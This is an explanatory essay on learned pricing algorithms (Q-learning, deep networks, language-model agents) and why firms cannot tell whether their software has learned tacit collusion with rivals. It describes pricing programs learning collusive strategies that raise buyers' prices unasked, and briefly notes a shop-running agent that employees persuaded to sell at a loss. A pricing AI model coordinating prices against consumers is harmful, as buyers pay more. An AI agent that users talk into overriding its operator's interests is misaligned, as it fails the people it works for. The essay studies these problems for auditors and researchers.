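# Why firms may be unable to tell what their pricing algorithms have learned

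## Pricing software that learns its own strategy

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set the prices of goods or services. Hotels and airlines have relied on it since the 1980s, and online marketplaces have since brought it to small sellers. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that more than a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015. Some newer programs work out a pricing strategy from their own experience, and a firm that runs one may not know what strategy the program has learned. This matters most when the strategy includes coordination with rivals, because buyers then pay more even though nobody at the firm programmed the coordination or asked for it.

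### Written rules and learners

The older kind of pricing software follows a rule that a person wrote. "Match the cheapest rival minus 1%, but never go below £10" is a complete strategy. If the cheapest rival drops to £12, the software charges £11.88, and anyone who has read the rule can work that out in advance. Amazon offers its sellers a tool of this sort, which lets them choose whether to price below, at or just above the lowest price in the store and requires them to set a minimum. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which people build such rules and can test them on a screen by entering both sellers' last prices and seeing how the rule would respond. If a rule has only a handful of settings, a participant can almost fully inspect it this way in a few minutes.

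When pricing software learns its own strategy, no line of code states that strategy. In *Algorithmic pricing, Artificial Intelligence and the intensity of competition*, Calzolari (2021) writes that programmers still specify the aim (say, maximum profit), the data the program monitors, and how it explores. The program learns the rest by interacting with the market.

Commercial products often mix the two. The Danish company A2i Systems sells petrol retailers a system called PriceCast. According to the company's *How A2i PriceCast Turns Fuel Pricing Into a Learning Machine*, the customer sets targets and boundaries, the software recommends prices within them and learns from every sale, and a person approves each change. The company's *How We Compare* describes analysts widening the permitted range as their trust grows, until a site runs with minimal restrictions. A retailer can tell from such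 boundaries which prices are ruled out, but not what the software has learned to do within them.

### How a Q-learner works

Most research on the subject uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In each period the program observes a state, which is the information it uses to set its price, such as last period's prices, the stock left or the time of day. It then sets a price (the action) and receives a profit (the reward). Its policy, or strategy, is the rule that gives the price it would set in every state it could face. These include states that occur in normal operation (on-path states) and states that would arise only if someone departed from the usual prices (off-path states).

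Q-learning is the simplest widely studied method. The program keeps a Q-table, with a row for each state and a column for each price. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that state and pricing as well as possible afterwards. After every period the program revises one cell:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, a is the price the program charged, π is the profit it earned, and s′ is the state that followed. The last term is the best entry in the row for s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts. In a hypothetical example, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, both sellers charged 1.78 last period, and the cell for a price of 1.60 holds 6.00. The program charges 1.60, earns 0.355, and reaches a state whose best entry is 6.20. The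 new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.04.

A program that always charged the price with the highest estimate would never test whether its other estimates were wrong. It therefore explores by sometimes picking a price at random, with a probability that usually shrinks over time. Learning this way is slow. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the policies took 850,000 periods on average to stop changing at one typical setting.

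It is doubtful that many firms price with a literal Q-table. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that the method is widespread in commerce, while *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) points to companies that use reinforcement learning more broadly and to vendors who sell self-learning tools to small marketplace sellers. The Q-table is best treated as a test case because it is the most transparent kind of learner. Anything that is hard to find out about a Q-table is unlikely to be easier to find out about the systems firms buy.

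### Neural networks and language models as price setters

A table becomes unworkable once the state includes more than a few quantities. A deep Q-network replaces it with a neural network, which takes the state as input and returns an estimated value for each price. Training adjusts the network's weights to move its estimates towards the target in the formula above. Because all states share those weights, one experience can shift the estimates for many states, including some the program has never encountered.

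The best-documented deployment is on Tmall, Alibaba's retail site. *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that networks of this type, and a variant that outputs an exact price, set daily prices for thousands of items there from July 2018. The networks used data on prices, sales, customer traffic and similar products, and their reward was based on revenue per visitor. Because untrained networks could quickly lose a lot of money, the team first trained them on past sales and on the decisions of human pricing specialists. The networks later outperformed manual pricing.

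*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a study of German petrol stations, reports that the pricing software PriceCast relies on neural networks. The researchers did not know exactly how the software was designed or which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. In the version they published in 2024, margins in markets with two or three stations rose only where every station had adopted such software. This suggests that competition weakened, but it cannot show what any one program had learned.

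A firm using a language-model agent writes a prompt that describes the aim and supplies recent market data, and the model returns a price, often with some written reasoning. The model doesn't fill in a table of profits, and it need not learn from scratch, since its training text already includes textbook accounts of competition and oligopoly. In the experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025), the prompt even set the seller's patience, by stating the time horizon over which the agent should maximise profit.

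Real deployments are recent and mostly small. Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office, including setting prices. Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that the shop lost money, partly because employees persuaded the agent to sell at a steep loss.

### The benchmark market

Experiments on learned pricing need a market in which the competitive price is known. Most use some version of the one in Calvano and colleagues' study, which *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes as the standard benchmark. Two sellers offer similar but distinct products. Each unit costs 1 to supply, and each product has a quality of 2. The sellers set their prices at the same moment, round after round. Seller 1's share of the potential buyers follows a logit formula:

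q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1], with μ = 0.25

The 1 in the denominator stands for buyers who purchase from neither seller. The parameter μ measures how different buyers consider the products; the closer it is to zero, the more strongly buyers favor the cheaper one. Seller 1's profit per round is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

The competitive price, also called the Nash price, is the price at which neither seller gains from changing its own price in a single round. Here it is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises the two sellers' joint profit, is about 1.92. Any price above the competitive one is supracompetitive. To compare results across markets, Calvano and colleagues define the profit gain:

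Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means competitive profits and a Δ of 1 means monopoly profits. Across the whole range of learning settings they tried, their Q-learners reached a Δ of between 0.7 and 0.9. When both sellers settled on the same price, the most common one was 1.78. The formulas above give these profits:

| Prices in the round | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Δ |
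|---|---|---|---|
| Both competitive (about 1.47) | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0 |
| Both monopoly (about 1.92) | 0.337 | 0.337 | 1 |
| Both 1.78 | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.87 |
| Seller 1 cuts to 1.60, seller 2 stays at 1.78 | 0.355 | 0.225 | – |

Some studies measure prices, whereas Δ measures profits, and the two scales differ. A price of 1.78 lies 68% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price but yields 87% of the extra profit, because profit hardly changes near the monopoly price. Δ can also turn negative when prices are very high. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which puts language models into a four-seller version of this market, points out that sellers who price far above the monopoly level lose so many buyers that they earn less than under competition.

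### Tacit collusion

In the last row of the table, a seller charging 1.78 could earn 10% more that round by cutting its price to 1.60. Why would a program built to maximise profit keep the price at 1.78?

The classic answer is that the other seller would respond. If it never did, the cut would be profitable every time. Suppose instead that after the cut both sellers charge 1.54 for one round and then return to 1.78. In the round at 1.54 each earns about 0.250, which is 0.073 less than usual. The cut brought in only 0.032 extra, so it lowers total profit for a seller that values the next round's profit almost as much as the current round's.

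Firms collude tacitly when they keep prices high without an agreement, in the classic case because each expects its rivals to punish a price cut. Economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by such rewards and punishments, while competition law mostly looks for an agreement.

High prices alone do not prove that algorithms have learned to punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues cite work by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learners kept prices up even though they had no memory of past rounds and so could not punish anyone. Those learners may simply have failed to find a better strategy. To rule this out in their own market, Calvano and colleagues removed the conditions that punishment needs. Learners without memory made only modest gains. Lowering the discount factor δ to 0.35, so that future losses counted for little, cut the profit gain Δ from above 0.8 to 0.16. Both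 results are consistent with punishment having kept prices high.

Yet high prices can also persist among sellers that are optimising well and making no threats. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes a proof by Natalie Collina, Aaron Roth and colleagues in which one seller ignores its rival and picks its prices at random with fixed probabilities. Prices stay high if the rival uses a certain well-behaved type of learning algorithm, and neither seller gains by switching to another algorithm.

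### Four things a firm might mean by "knowing" its algorithm

A manager who says "we know how our pricing works" could mean several things, and once the software learns, some of them can soon be true while others are false.

Having the code is the weakest reason to think a firm knows its software's pricing strategy. The code for a written rule contains the strategy itself, but the code for a Q-learner contains the update formula and exploration schedule, and almost nothing about which prices it will charge. Calvano and colleagues ran the same code with the same settings 1,000 times. Both sellers settled on one identical, constant price in little more than a quarter of the runs; in the others, they charged different prices, cycled between prices, or did both. A firm that rents its software from a vendor may not have the code.

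Reading the policy is harder because it means knowing which price the trained program would set in every state, including off-path states. With a Q-table, someone can print these prices, though even this small market has 225 states. A neural network has no such list, so someone has to query it state by state. Keppo and colleagues argue that firms have no more insight into the workings of language models than researchers do.

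A firm may care less about the whole policy than about predicting what the software will do if a new competitor opens or costs jump. It can sometimes find out without understanding the policy, by running a copy of the program on invented data. But the copy gives only the firm's own next price, and how market prices change after that depends on rivals' software, which the firm cannot run. If the program is still learning, the prediction also goes out of date.

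Knowing why prices are high is harder still, and even researchers with complete access to the algorithms disagree about it. Calvano and colleagues could look up what their learners would do in any circumstances, and they concluded that punishment kept prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market, froze their tables, and reached a different conclusion. In most pairs, the rival's price dropped after a forced price increase much as it did after a cut, which is odd for a rule meant to deter undercutting. They also calculated the most profitable departure from the usual prices against each frozen partner, and found that it would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. They argue that the high prices last because the learners never tried this departure.

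## Why a learned strategy is hard to read even when every number is visible

This disagreement is about the easiest kind of learner to inspect. Calvano and colleagues had both sellers' complete Q-tables for every session. They say their study was the first to document clearly that independent pricing programs learn collusive strategies, since earlier work had looked mainly at outcomes. Yet they found it "not straightforward" to describe those strategies completely.

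Calvano and colleagues could see their algorithms' strategies in full, without having to infer them from behavior as researchers do with human subjects. But they had no way to put the strategies into words, because each strategy assigns one of 15 prices to each of 225 states, and the assignments vary considerably from session to session.

### Why an average does not describe the strategies

Averaging, the usual way to summarize 1,000 varying objects, can produce a result that matches none of them. Suppose three pairs of programs have settled at prices of 1.70, 1.78 and 1.85. If both sellers charged 1.78 last period, a program from the second pair charges 1.78 again. This state is unusual for programs from the other two pairs, which charge, say, 1.54 and 1.58. The average is about 1.63, which none of the three programs would charge.

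Similarly, the average strategy in the simulations was almost flat and stayed at fairly competitive prices, although the programs charged high prices in normal operation. Averaging only the sessions that had settled on the same pair of prices necessarily produced a spike at that pair, with lower prices elsewhere. Beyond that, Calvano and colleagues saw no recognizable pattern. They concluded that exactly how two programs coordinate depends on their past interactions.

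### A table that no short rule sums up

A learned strategy can be hard to read because its prices show little visible pattern, even when all 225 of them fit on one page. To separate the effect of the table's size from that of its content, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two strategies by hand into a table with the same 225 rows and 15 columns. One follows a rule that fits in a sentence, charging the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold and a high price otherwise. They then drew each strategy as a heat map, with one colored square per state. The handwritten strategies appeared as clean bands, while the learned ones looked "salt-and-pepper", with no visible structure away from the usual prices.

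They also looked for a textbook pattern in the learned tables. They held a seller's own last price at its usual level and compared its response to each possible rival price with the response that would earn the most in a single round. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two responses rise and fall together, and −1 that they move in opposite directions. The average across 2,048 programs was 0.18, and individual values ranged from −0.70 to 0.84.

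Almost none of the strategies possible in this market can be described in 100 characters or fewer, if each text describes at most one strategy. The market allows 15^225 different strategies, a number with 265 digits. With letters, digits and a few punctuation marks (40 characters in all), one can write fewer than 10^161 different texts of up to 100 characters. A learned strategy might still have a short description, because learning does not pick strategies at random, but nobody can assume that it does.

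The way Q-learning fills its table makes the strategy even harder to read. Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that the method treats prices as an unordered set of labels. It ignores the fact that 1.62 is close to 1.66, so what it learns about one price does not smooth its response to the next. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also report that many off-path entries kept their starting values or reflected only a handful of trials. A Q-table doesn't record how often the program tested each estimate, so a reader cannot tell which responses were well tested.

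Some learned strategies are simpler and can be described briefly, though the learning method does not guarantee this. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, for example, discusses its Q-learner in terms of "win-stay lose-shift", a rule that repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

### Drawing both strategies as a graph

Because averages failed, Calvano and colleagues studied the combined behavior of two programs that had learned together. They drew a directed graph with a dot for each of the 225 states and an arrow from each dot to the state that would come next if both sellers priced according to their tables. Following the arrows from any dot shows all the prices that would come after it.

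In the published graph, every state eventually leads to the pair's usual prices. The route takes 6 steps on average and 18 at most, and many routes pass through the same few states. When the states are arranged by price, the arrows between them lead first to low prices and then back up. In 92% of sessions, every state led back to the usual prices.

Much of that tendency to return comes from having only 225 states. Two fixed strategies must end in a repeating loop, because sooner or later a state comes up again. To check how much of the pattern would arise by chance, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso drew graphs for pairs of tables filled with random numbers. In these graphs, the largest group of states leading to a single loop covered 77.5% of all states on average. In trained pairs it covered 99.3%, so training clearly adds something.

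Calzolari, who co-wrote the original study, later showed two drawings of such a graph at a workshop and labelled them "Not too informative". He called this a problem of explainability, then described how his team had instead forced a price cut and watched the response.

A computer may still be able to use a strategy graph that a person cannot read. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) starts with a version of the market that has only three prices and so nine states. This is small enough to list all 101 equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither seller gains by switching. In the competitive example, every state leads straight to the competitive prices. In the collusive examples, nearly all states pass through the one where both sellers charge the lowest price before leading back to the high prices.

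They turned such differences into measures, for example the largest number of return routes that run through any single state, and trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners in the 15-price market. Three of the measures, which use no information about demand or price levels, correlated with the profit gain Δ at strengths between 0.57 and 0.67. These correlations are informative but too weak to judge any one pair reliably.

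The measures also leave out everything outside the largest connected part of the graph. In the three-price market, they therefore miss 27 equilibria in which a high price lasts until one seller cuts it, after which both sellers charge the low price forever.

An authority that could query both programs could draw such a graph. A firm could not, because it has only its own table.

### How fast the table grows

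In a less simple market, the size of the Q-table also makes it hard to read. With m possible prices, n sellers and k rounds of memory, a state is one combination of n × k past prices, so there are m^(nk) states. The Q-table has a column for each price and therefore m^(nk) × m entries.

| Market | States | Entries in the Q-table |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, 15 prices, one round of memory | 225 | 3,375 |
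| Three sellers, 15 prices, one round | 3,375 | 50,625 |
| Four sellers, 15 prices, one round | 50,625 | 759,375 |
| Two sellers, 15 prices, two rounds | 50,625 | 759,375 |
| Two sellers, 100 prices, one round | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The strategy is shorter than the table because it contains only the best price in each row. At one price per second, reading it takes under four minutes for the smallest market and 14 hours for the market with four sellers. In the smallest market, remembering a second round of prices lengthens the strategy as much as adding two competitors.

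A computer could search all 50,625 states in seconds and list those in which the firm's program responds to a rival's price cut with a price below 1.50. But the search would find only the pattern someone thought to look for, and the list would not show whether those states would ever occur.

Calvano and colleagues note that if the exploration schedule stays the same, a larger table greatly reduces effective exploration. The program then tests each entry less often, so more of the table consists of guesses left over from the start of training.

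### What a neural network adds

*Algorithmic Collusion* (Hettich, 2021) puts deep Q-networks into the same two-seller market. Each network passes the two sellers' last prices through two layers of 32 units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The final layer returns the 15 estimated values, one for each price.

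This network has 1,647 weights and constants, fewer than half the 3,375 numbers in the table. With three sellers, the network has 1,679 and the table has 50,625. Judged by size alone, the network should be easier to read.

A neural network is harder to read than a Q-table because its individual numbers have no meaning on their own. One cell of a Q-table gives the estimated value of charging 1.60 after both sellers charged 1.78. Hettich's network uses up to 1,185 of its 1,647 numbers to compute that one estimate, and it uses the same numbers to compute the estimates for every other state. This is called a distributed representation. Hettich notes that making one estimate more accurate makes others less accurate. Because the estimates share numbers, an engineer who dislikes one response cannot correct it by changing a single number, as they could in a Q-table.

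Shared weights make a strategy easier to read in one respect, because nearby states tend to get similar prices. Hettich averaged the strategies from 50 runs and got a smooth surface, whereas the averaged Q-tables showed no pattern. The average program roughly held its price in the middle of the range, undercut when prices approached the monopoly level, and raised its price when both sellers were near the competitive level. Hettich compares this to win-stay lose-shift. But a smooth average can still mislead a firm, whose own program comes from only one run. Frick, who trained a different kind of network in this market, warns that no individual program follows the mean strategy.

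A single network's behavior still fits on a chart when the network has two inputs. Frick drew one for a pair of trained networks, tracing where prices would go from many starting points. The chart shows two points where prices settle, one at the competitive price and one at a very high price. Prices return to the high point after a small departure from it, but fall to the competitive price after a larger one. Other runs had one or two such points, at different prices.

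Commercial systems take in far more than two prices. Suppose a network uses 20 quantities, such as stock, time of day, website traffic and several rivals' prices, and an engineer tests each at only 10 levels. Trying all 10^20 combinations at a million queries per second would take about three million years. If the inputs are continuous, even this grid leaves gaps, and the price may jump between two neighboring test points.

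The engineer also cannot rely on varying one input at a time, because inputs interact. Low stock might raise the price on most days but lower it when a rival has just started a sale. With 20 inputs, 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three could interact this way.

Faster computers help when the difficulty is the number of states, at least while the states can still be listed. When the strategy is distributed across a network's weights, an engineer can query the network for its prices instead of interpreting the weights. In the 225-state market, this recovers the full list. But the list may still have no short description, and in that case neither more computing power nor better access to the program would produce one.

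### The same code can produce different strategies

Studying one well-documented copy of its pricing software won't tell a firm what other copies have learned, because training depends on chance. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In a pricing network, it typically determines the initial weights, the prices the program tries while exploring, and the past data it reuses in training. If the rival's program is also learning, small differences can grow, because an unusual price early on changes what the rival learns, which changes the prices the first program sees later.

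In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) gave both sellers the same algorithm, settings and training procedure. The two programs still developed differently because they learned from different samples of data. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. Besides Q-tables and deep Q-networks, they tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a network to choose prices directly and limits how much each update can change it.

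Frick used soft actor-critic, in which one network estimates how profitable each price is and another sets the price. Across 100 seeds, Δ ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. About one run in ten ended above 0.5, while most were no higher than 0.4, Frick's benchmark for uniformly random pricing. Only 36% of the tested price cuts were unprofitable for the seller that made them. Many of these runs therefore did not show the deterrence that economists require to call pricing collusive.

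The results look even less uniform side by side. All of them come from the two-seller benchmark market:

| Study | Learner | Runs | Profit gain Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hettich | Deep Q-network | 50 | 0.63 on average |
| Deng and colleagues | Deep Q-network | 20 | About 0.1 |
| Deng and colleagues | PPO | 20 | Near 0 |
| Deng and colleagues | Q-table | 20 | About 0.6 |
| Frick | Soft actor-critic | 100 | 0.1 to 0.6, about 0.3 on average |
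| Frick | PPO | Not stated | Above 0.8 |

Of the two studies of deep Q-networks, one found strong price increases and the other weak ones after the same number of rounds. The two PPO results differ even more. Frick adds that PPO reached its high profits by charging high prices whatever the rival did, rather than by punishing price cuts. The studies differ in design. For example, Hettich's networks maximized average profit per round, while those of Deng and colleagues discounted future profit. Neither study isolates which difference accounts for the gap. Knowing that a vendor uses "deep Q-learning" or "PPO" therefore helps very little in predicting prices.

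Language-model agents vary too, even when they start from the same trained model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) tested one such agent against Exp3, a simple learning algorithm that gradually favors the prices that have earned it the most. Across three random seeds, the study's measure of price elevation ranged from 0.19 to 0.64. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely, but they show that a single trial run is a poor guide to how the agent will price.

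Whether an agent colludes also depends on its rival. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two patient agents reached sustained collusion after 195 rounds on average. When the researchers paired an agent with a Q-learner, the two never reached sustained collusion within 1,000 rounds, whether the Q-learner's table was frozen or still changing.

### What reading the code can show

Reviewing a learning program's code is still useful, because a reviewer would notice an instruction to maximize two sellers' joint profit or a data feed from a competitor's system.

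The code does not show what the program will learn, though, and even sensible guesses can be wrong. For example, withholding rivals' prices from a program may not stop it from coordinating with them. When Deng and colleagues restricted their Q-table learners to their own past prices, prices ended up near the competitive level with one or two rounds of memory but rose with longer memory. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, by contrast, cite earlier research in which learners that saw only their own last price went on colluding even with unfamiliar partners.

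Other settings have effects that a reader of the code would have no reason to suspect. A deep Q-network trains on stored past experiences, and one line of code sets how many it keeps. Hettich found that sellers whose networks kept few experiences stayed near competitive profits, while those whose networks kept more than 5,000 could earn about as much as Q-learners. He discovered this by running the market with many different settings.

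If a firm has kept the code, the random seed and all the training data, it may be able to repeat the training and get the same weights. This confirms where the strategy came from, but gives the firm only the numbers it already had.

A rival can change what an existing strategy does. Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had finished learning with new partners from other sessions and let them keep learning. Average Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2. It rose again as the programs adapted, which took less than a tenth of the original training time. If a competitor replaces its software, a firm's program may therefore learn a new strategy fairly quickly, even if no one changes the firm's own code.

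## Why sales records do not reveal the strategy

A firm that cannot read its program's policy can still examine its pricing log. A good log records the prices, the program's inputs, the units sold and the profit for every round, but it covers only on-path behavior, meaning the prices the program set in states that actually occurred. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that on-path data alone cannot identify why prices are high. Because this limit comes from the log, it applies equally to Q-tables, neural networks and language-model agents.

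A log can cover very few states. In 64% of Calvano and colleagues' sessions, both programs settled on constant prices, so a log that started after that point would show only one of the 225 states, however long it ran. In another 24%, prices cycled between two states. If both sellers always charge 1.78, the log shows how the firm's program responds to that pair of prices but not to the other 224. Each of those 224 responses could be any of 15 prices, so 15^224 policies would produce the same log.

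Logs from the training period cover more states, but they mix random exploration with the responses of earlier versions of the policy.

### Two policies with one log

Suppose a firm in the benchmark market runs one of two policies. Policy A always charges 1.78. Policy B also charges 1.78, but if the rival undercuts that price, B charges 1.54 for the next two rounds and then returns to 1.78. As long as the rival keeps charging 1.78, A and B leave identical logs, and each seller earns a profit of 0.323 in every round.

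Against A, the rival can cut to 1.60 and earn 0.355, which is 10% more, and it can do so every round. Against B, it earns 0.355 once. In each of the next two rounds it can earn at most 0.252, by charging about 1.50. The table adds up the rival's future profit, with each round counting for 95% as much as the one before (δ = 0.95):

| The rival's plan | Total profit against A | Total profit against B |
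|---|---|---|
| Never cut | 6.46 | 6.46 |
| Cut to 1.60 once | 6.49 | 6.36 |
| Cut to 1.60 whenever the firm charges 1.78 | 7.11 | 5.76 |

The rival does best against B by keeping the price where it is, but against A by permanently undercutting the firm, which would reduce the firm's profit by 30%, from 0.323 to 0.225 a round. The part of the policy missing from the log therefore determines whether the high price lasts when a rival looks for better options.

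A log of competitive prices does not rule out collusive strategies either. Eschenbaum and Meylahn note that, in their three-price market, such strategies can be present even where profits are competitive (Δ = 0). For example, two programs might both follow the rule of keeping a high price until someone cuts it, then charging the low price forever. If they start at the low price, they stay there, and their log looks like ordinary competition.

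### Other explanations for a high price

A high price may also reflect costs or buyers' preferences rather than the rival's expected response. In the benchmark market, 1.78 would be the competitive price if each unit cost about 1.35 instead of 1, or if buyers saw the two products as roughly twice as different, with μ at 0.48 instead of 0.25.

Some of a firm's costs never appear in its accounts. Letting an apartment today, for instance, means giving up the chance to let it to someone else next month. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) simulated the Boston rental market. To get a competitive benchmark, they assumed that the observed rents were competitive and calculated the hidden cost each apartment must then have. For the middle half of the apartments, this cost was between 82% and 88% of the rent, which they considered reasonable.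 Lower hidden costs combined with coordination would also fit the same rents.

Higher profits after a firm adopts new software are also ambiguous. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) argue in *Beyond Human Intervention* that field studies cannot separate collusive strategies from better pricing models that firms may have introduced at the same time. The German petrol data partly answer this objection, because a better pricing model should have raised margins for a lone adopter too, and in small markets those margins did not rise.

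### High prices from a mistaken demand estimate

Sellers can also reach high prices by misjudging how customers respond to prices. Many firms estimate how sales depend on their own price, choose the price that looks most profitable, and repeat this as new data arrive. *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) studies two sellers who do this while leaving the other's price out of their estimates. Depending on what the sellers know and how they estimate, prices can end at the competitive level, at the level that is best for both sellers jointly, or at many other levels that depend on where prices started. Both sellers can earn more than they would under competition.

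An example from Baek and colleagues illustrates the error. Each seller's sales are 1 − p + 0.5r, where p is its own price and r is its rival's, and there are no costs. The competitive price is 0.67 and the monopoly price is 1. Suppose both sellers raise their prices from 0.60 to 0.65. Each seller's own increase reduces its sales by 0.05, but its rival's increase adds 0.025. A seller that ignores its rival's price sees a loss of only 0.025 and concludes that buyers are half as sensitive to price as they really are.

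If the two prices had always moved together, the seller would estimate its sales as 1 − 0.5p. Its estimated revenue, p × (1 − 0.5p), would be highest at a price of 1, which is the monopoly price. Neither seller has threatened or punished the other, and each believes it is only responding to its customers.

Cooper and colleagues showed that such outcomes are possible. For each target price, they constructed a short history that leaves prices stuck there. Baek and colleagues asked whether these outcomes also arise from more natural starting conditions. In their model, sellers first try random prices independently and then start optimizing. If both begin with prices averaging 0.60, their estimates at first lead them both to raise prices. Because the prices now rise together, buyers seem less sensitive to price, and the next estimates lead the sellers to raise prices further. With little initial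 variation and enough time, prices approach 1. If both sellers begin around 0.80, prices stay near 0.80. In the Boston simulation, which had 801 apartments and a more realistic demand model, rents ended above the competitive benchmark from most starting points, often within five rounds of optimizing.

This depends on sellers no longer experimenting once they start to optimize. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026), sellers keep adding random changes to their prices. If the changes remain large enough, prices converge to the competitive level even when every seller ignores its rivals. If the changes shrink too quickly, a range of final prices is possible. Three of the paper's simulations used the same settings and ran for 10,000 rounds. One ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive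 Dynamic Pricing* (2026) likewise finds that the error disappears when sellers experiment independently, because their prices then stop moving together.

Wu and Zeevi also found that sellers who include rivals' prices learn the true demand and earn more than sellers who do not. Firms therefore have a reason to drop the mistaken model, so it is a less likely explanation for high prices that last for years.

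A firm that has recorded its rivals' prices can test for this error by including them in a new demand estimate. If buyers now look much more sensitive to the firm's own price, the old estimate understated that sensitivity and contributed to the problem. The test fails if the firm's price and its rivals' prices have always moved together, because the data then cannot separate their effects.

### The rival's half of the strategy

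Even if a firm knew its own policy completely, it could not tell whether mutual deterrence keeps the price high, because that also depends on the rival's policy. Suppose the firm runs policy B. It sees the same log whether the rival runs policy A or policy B. If the rival runs policy A, it would never respond to a price cut, and the price stays at 1.78 only because the firm's program never makes one. If the rival also runs policy B, each program deters the other from cutting its price.

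Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured how much prices depend on the partner by freezing their trained Q-learners and pairing them with new ones. Prices settled on average 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level when the programs faced the partners they had trained with, but only 13% when they faced partners from other training runs. The figure was 14% even when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

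In another test, the programs faced a scripted rival that kept its price high until someone undercut it, and then charged the competitive price forever. Of the 2,048 programs, 77% undercut it within four rounds, which ended the high prices for good. These same programs had mostly maintained high prices with their original partners. "Collusive" is therefore a better description of a pair of policies than of a single program.

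The rival's learning settings, such as its learning rate and exploration schedule, also matter, but a firm cannot look them up. Simulations usually give both sellers the same settings. When Grondin and colleagues let the settings differ, they found it difficult to reach an outcome in which every seller earned more than under competition.

### Programs that keep learning

An inspection shows only the policy in place at that time. If the program is still learning, a single sale can change the policy, because a Q-learner normally charges the price with the highest estimated value. Suppose that in some state its estimates are 6.460 for a price of 1.78 and 6.450 for a price of 1.60. It then experiments with 1.60, and the result points to a value of 6.550. With a learning rate of 0.15, the estimate for 1.60 rises to 6.465, so the program now charges 1.60 in that state.

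Such changes can continue for a long time. Calvano and colleagues considered learning complete when neither program's policy had changed for 100,000 rounds in a row. At a typical setting, this took 850,000 rounds on average, which would be about eight years for a seller that changed its price every five minutes and 97 years for one that changed it hourly. Newer methods are faster. Frick reports that soft actor-critic programs can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about six months at five-minute intervals.

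A firm can avoid this by training the program offline and freezing it before use. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat this as the normal case, although some commercial systems, such as PriceCast, learn from every sale. The rival's program can still change, and a frozen program cannot adapt to that change.

### What accidents and experiments reveal

In real markets, competitors mistype prices, run out of stock and hold sales, and some firms deliberately experiment with prices. These events push programs into unusual states, so real logs contain some off-path behavior. In the example above, a single accidental price cut by the rival would distinguish A from B. If a program is frozen, always sets the same price in the same state, and logs all its inputs, one observation is enough to show how it responds to that state.

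A disturbance reveals an untested response only if it changes something the program uses as an input. When Calvano and colleagues added moderate random shocks to demand, the profit gain Δ fell only from 0.85 to 0.80. But their programs set prices based only on past prices, so a demand shock by itself would not have moved a settled program off path.

How long a firm must wait depends on how often such events occur. Suppose the rival makes an error in 1% of rounds and is equally likely to land on any of the other 14 prices. The firm would need about 46 errors on average, or roughly 4,600 rounds, to see all 14. That is half a year of hourly pricing or more than 12 years of daily pricing. The firm would then know its program's responses to 14 of the 224 unusual states, plus any the market passed through on its way back to normal. If both sellers made independent errors at this rate, simultaneous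 errors would produce any particular state with both prices wrong about once in two million rounds.

The firm needs even more data if its program also responds to stock, traffic or the time of day, because the price would then vary even without a rival's error. A firm needs about 8 × (s/d)² incidents, by a standard statistical rule, for an 80% chance of detecting an average response of size d, where s is the standard deviation of the price due to other causes. If s is 0.20, six incidents would be enough to detect a drop from 1.78 to 1.54. Detecting a drop of 0.05 would take 128 incidents, or more than ten years at one a month. The firm could therefore detect a harsh punishment fairly soon, but might not detect a mild one in all the time it uses the program.

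These figures assume that the rival's price cuts are accidental, which is often untrue. If wholesale costs fall, the rival may cut its price, and the firm's program may follow because its own costs have also fallen. In the log, this looks like retaliation. The most useful price cuts are therefore those unrelated to costs or demand, such as those caused by a typing error or a randomized experiment by the rival.

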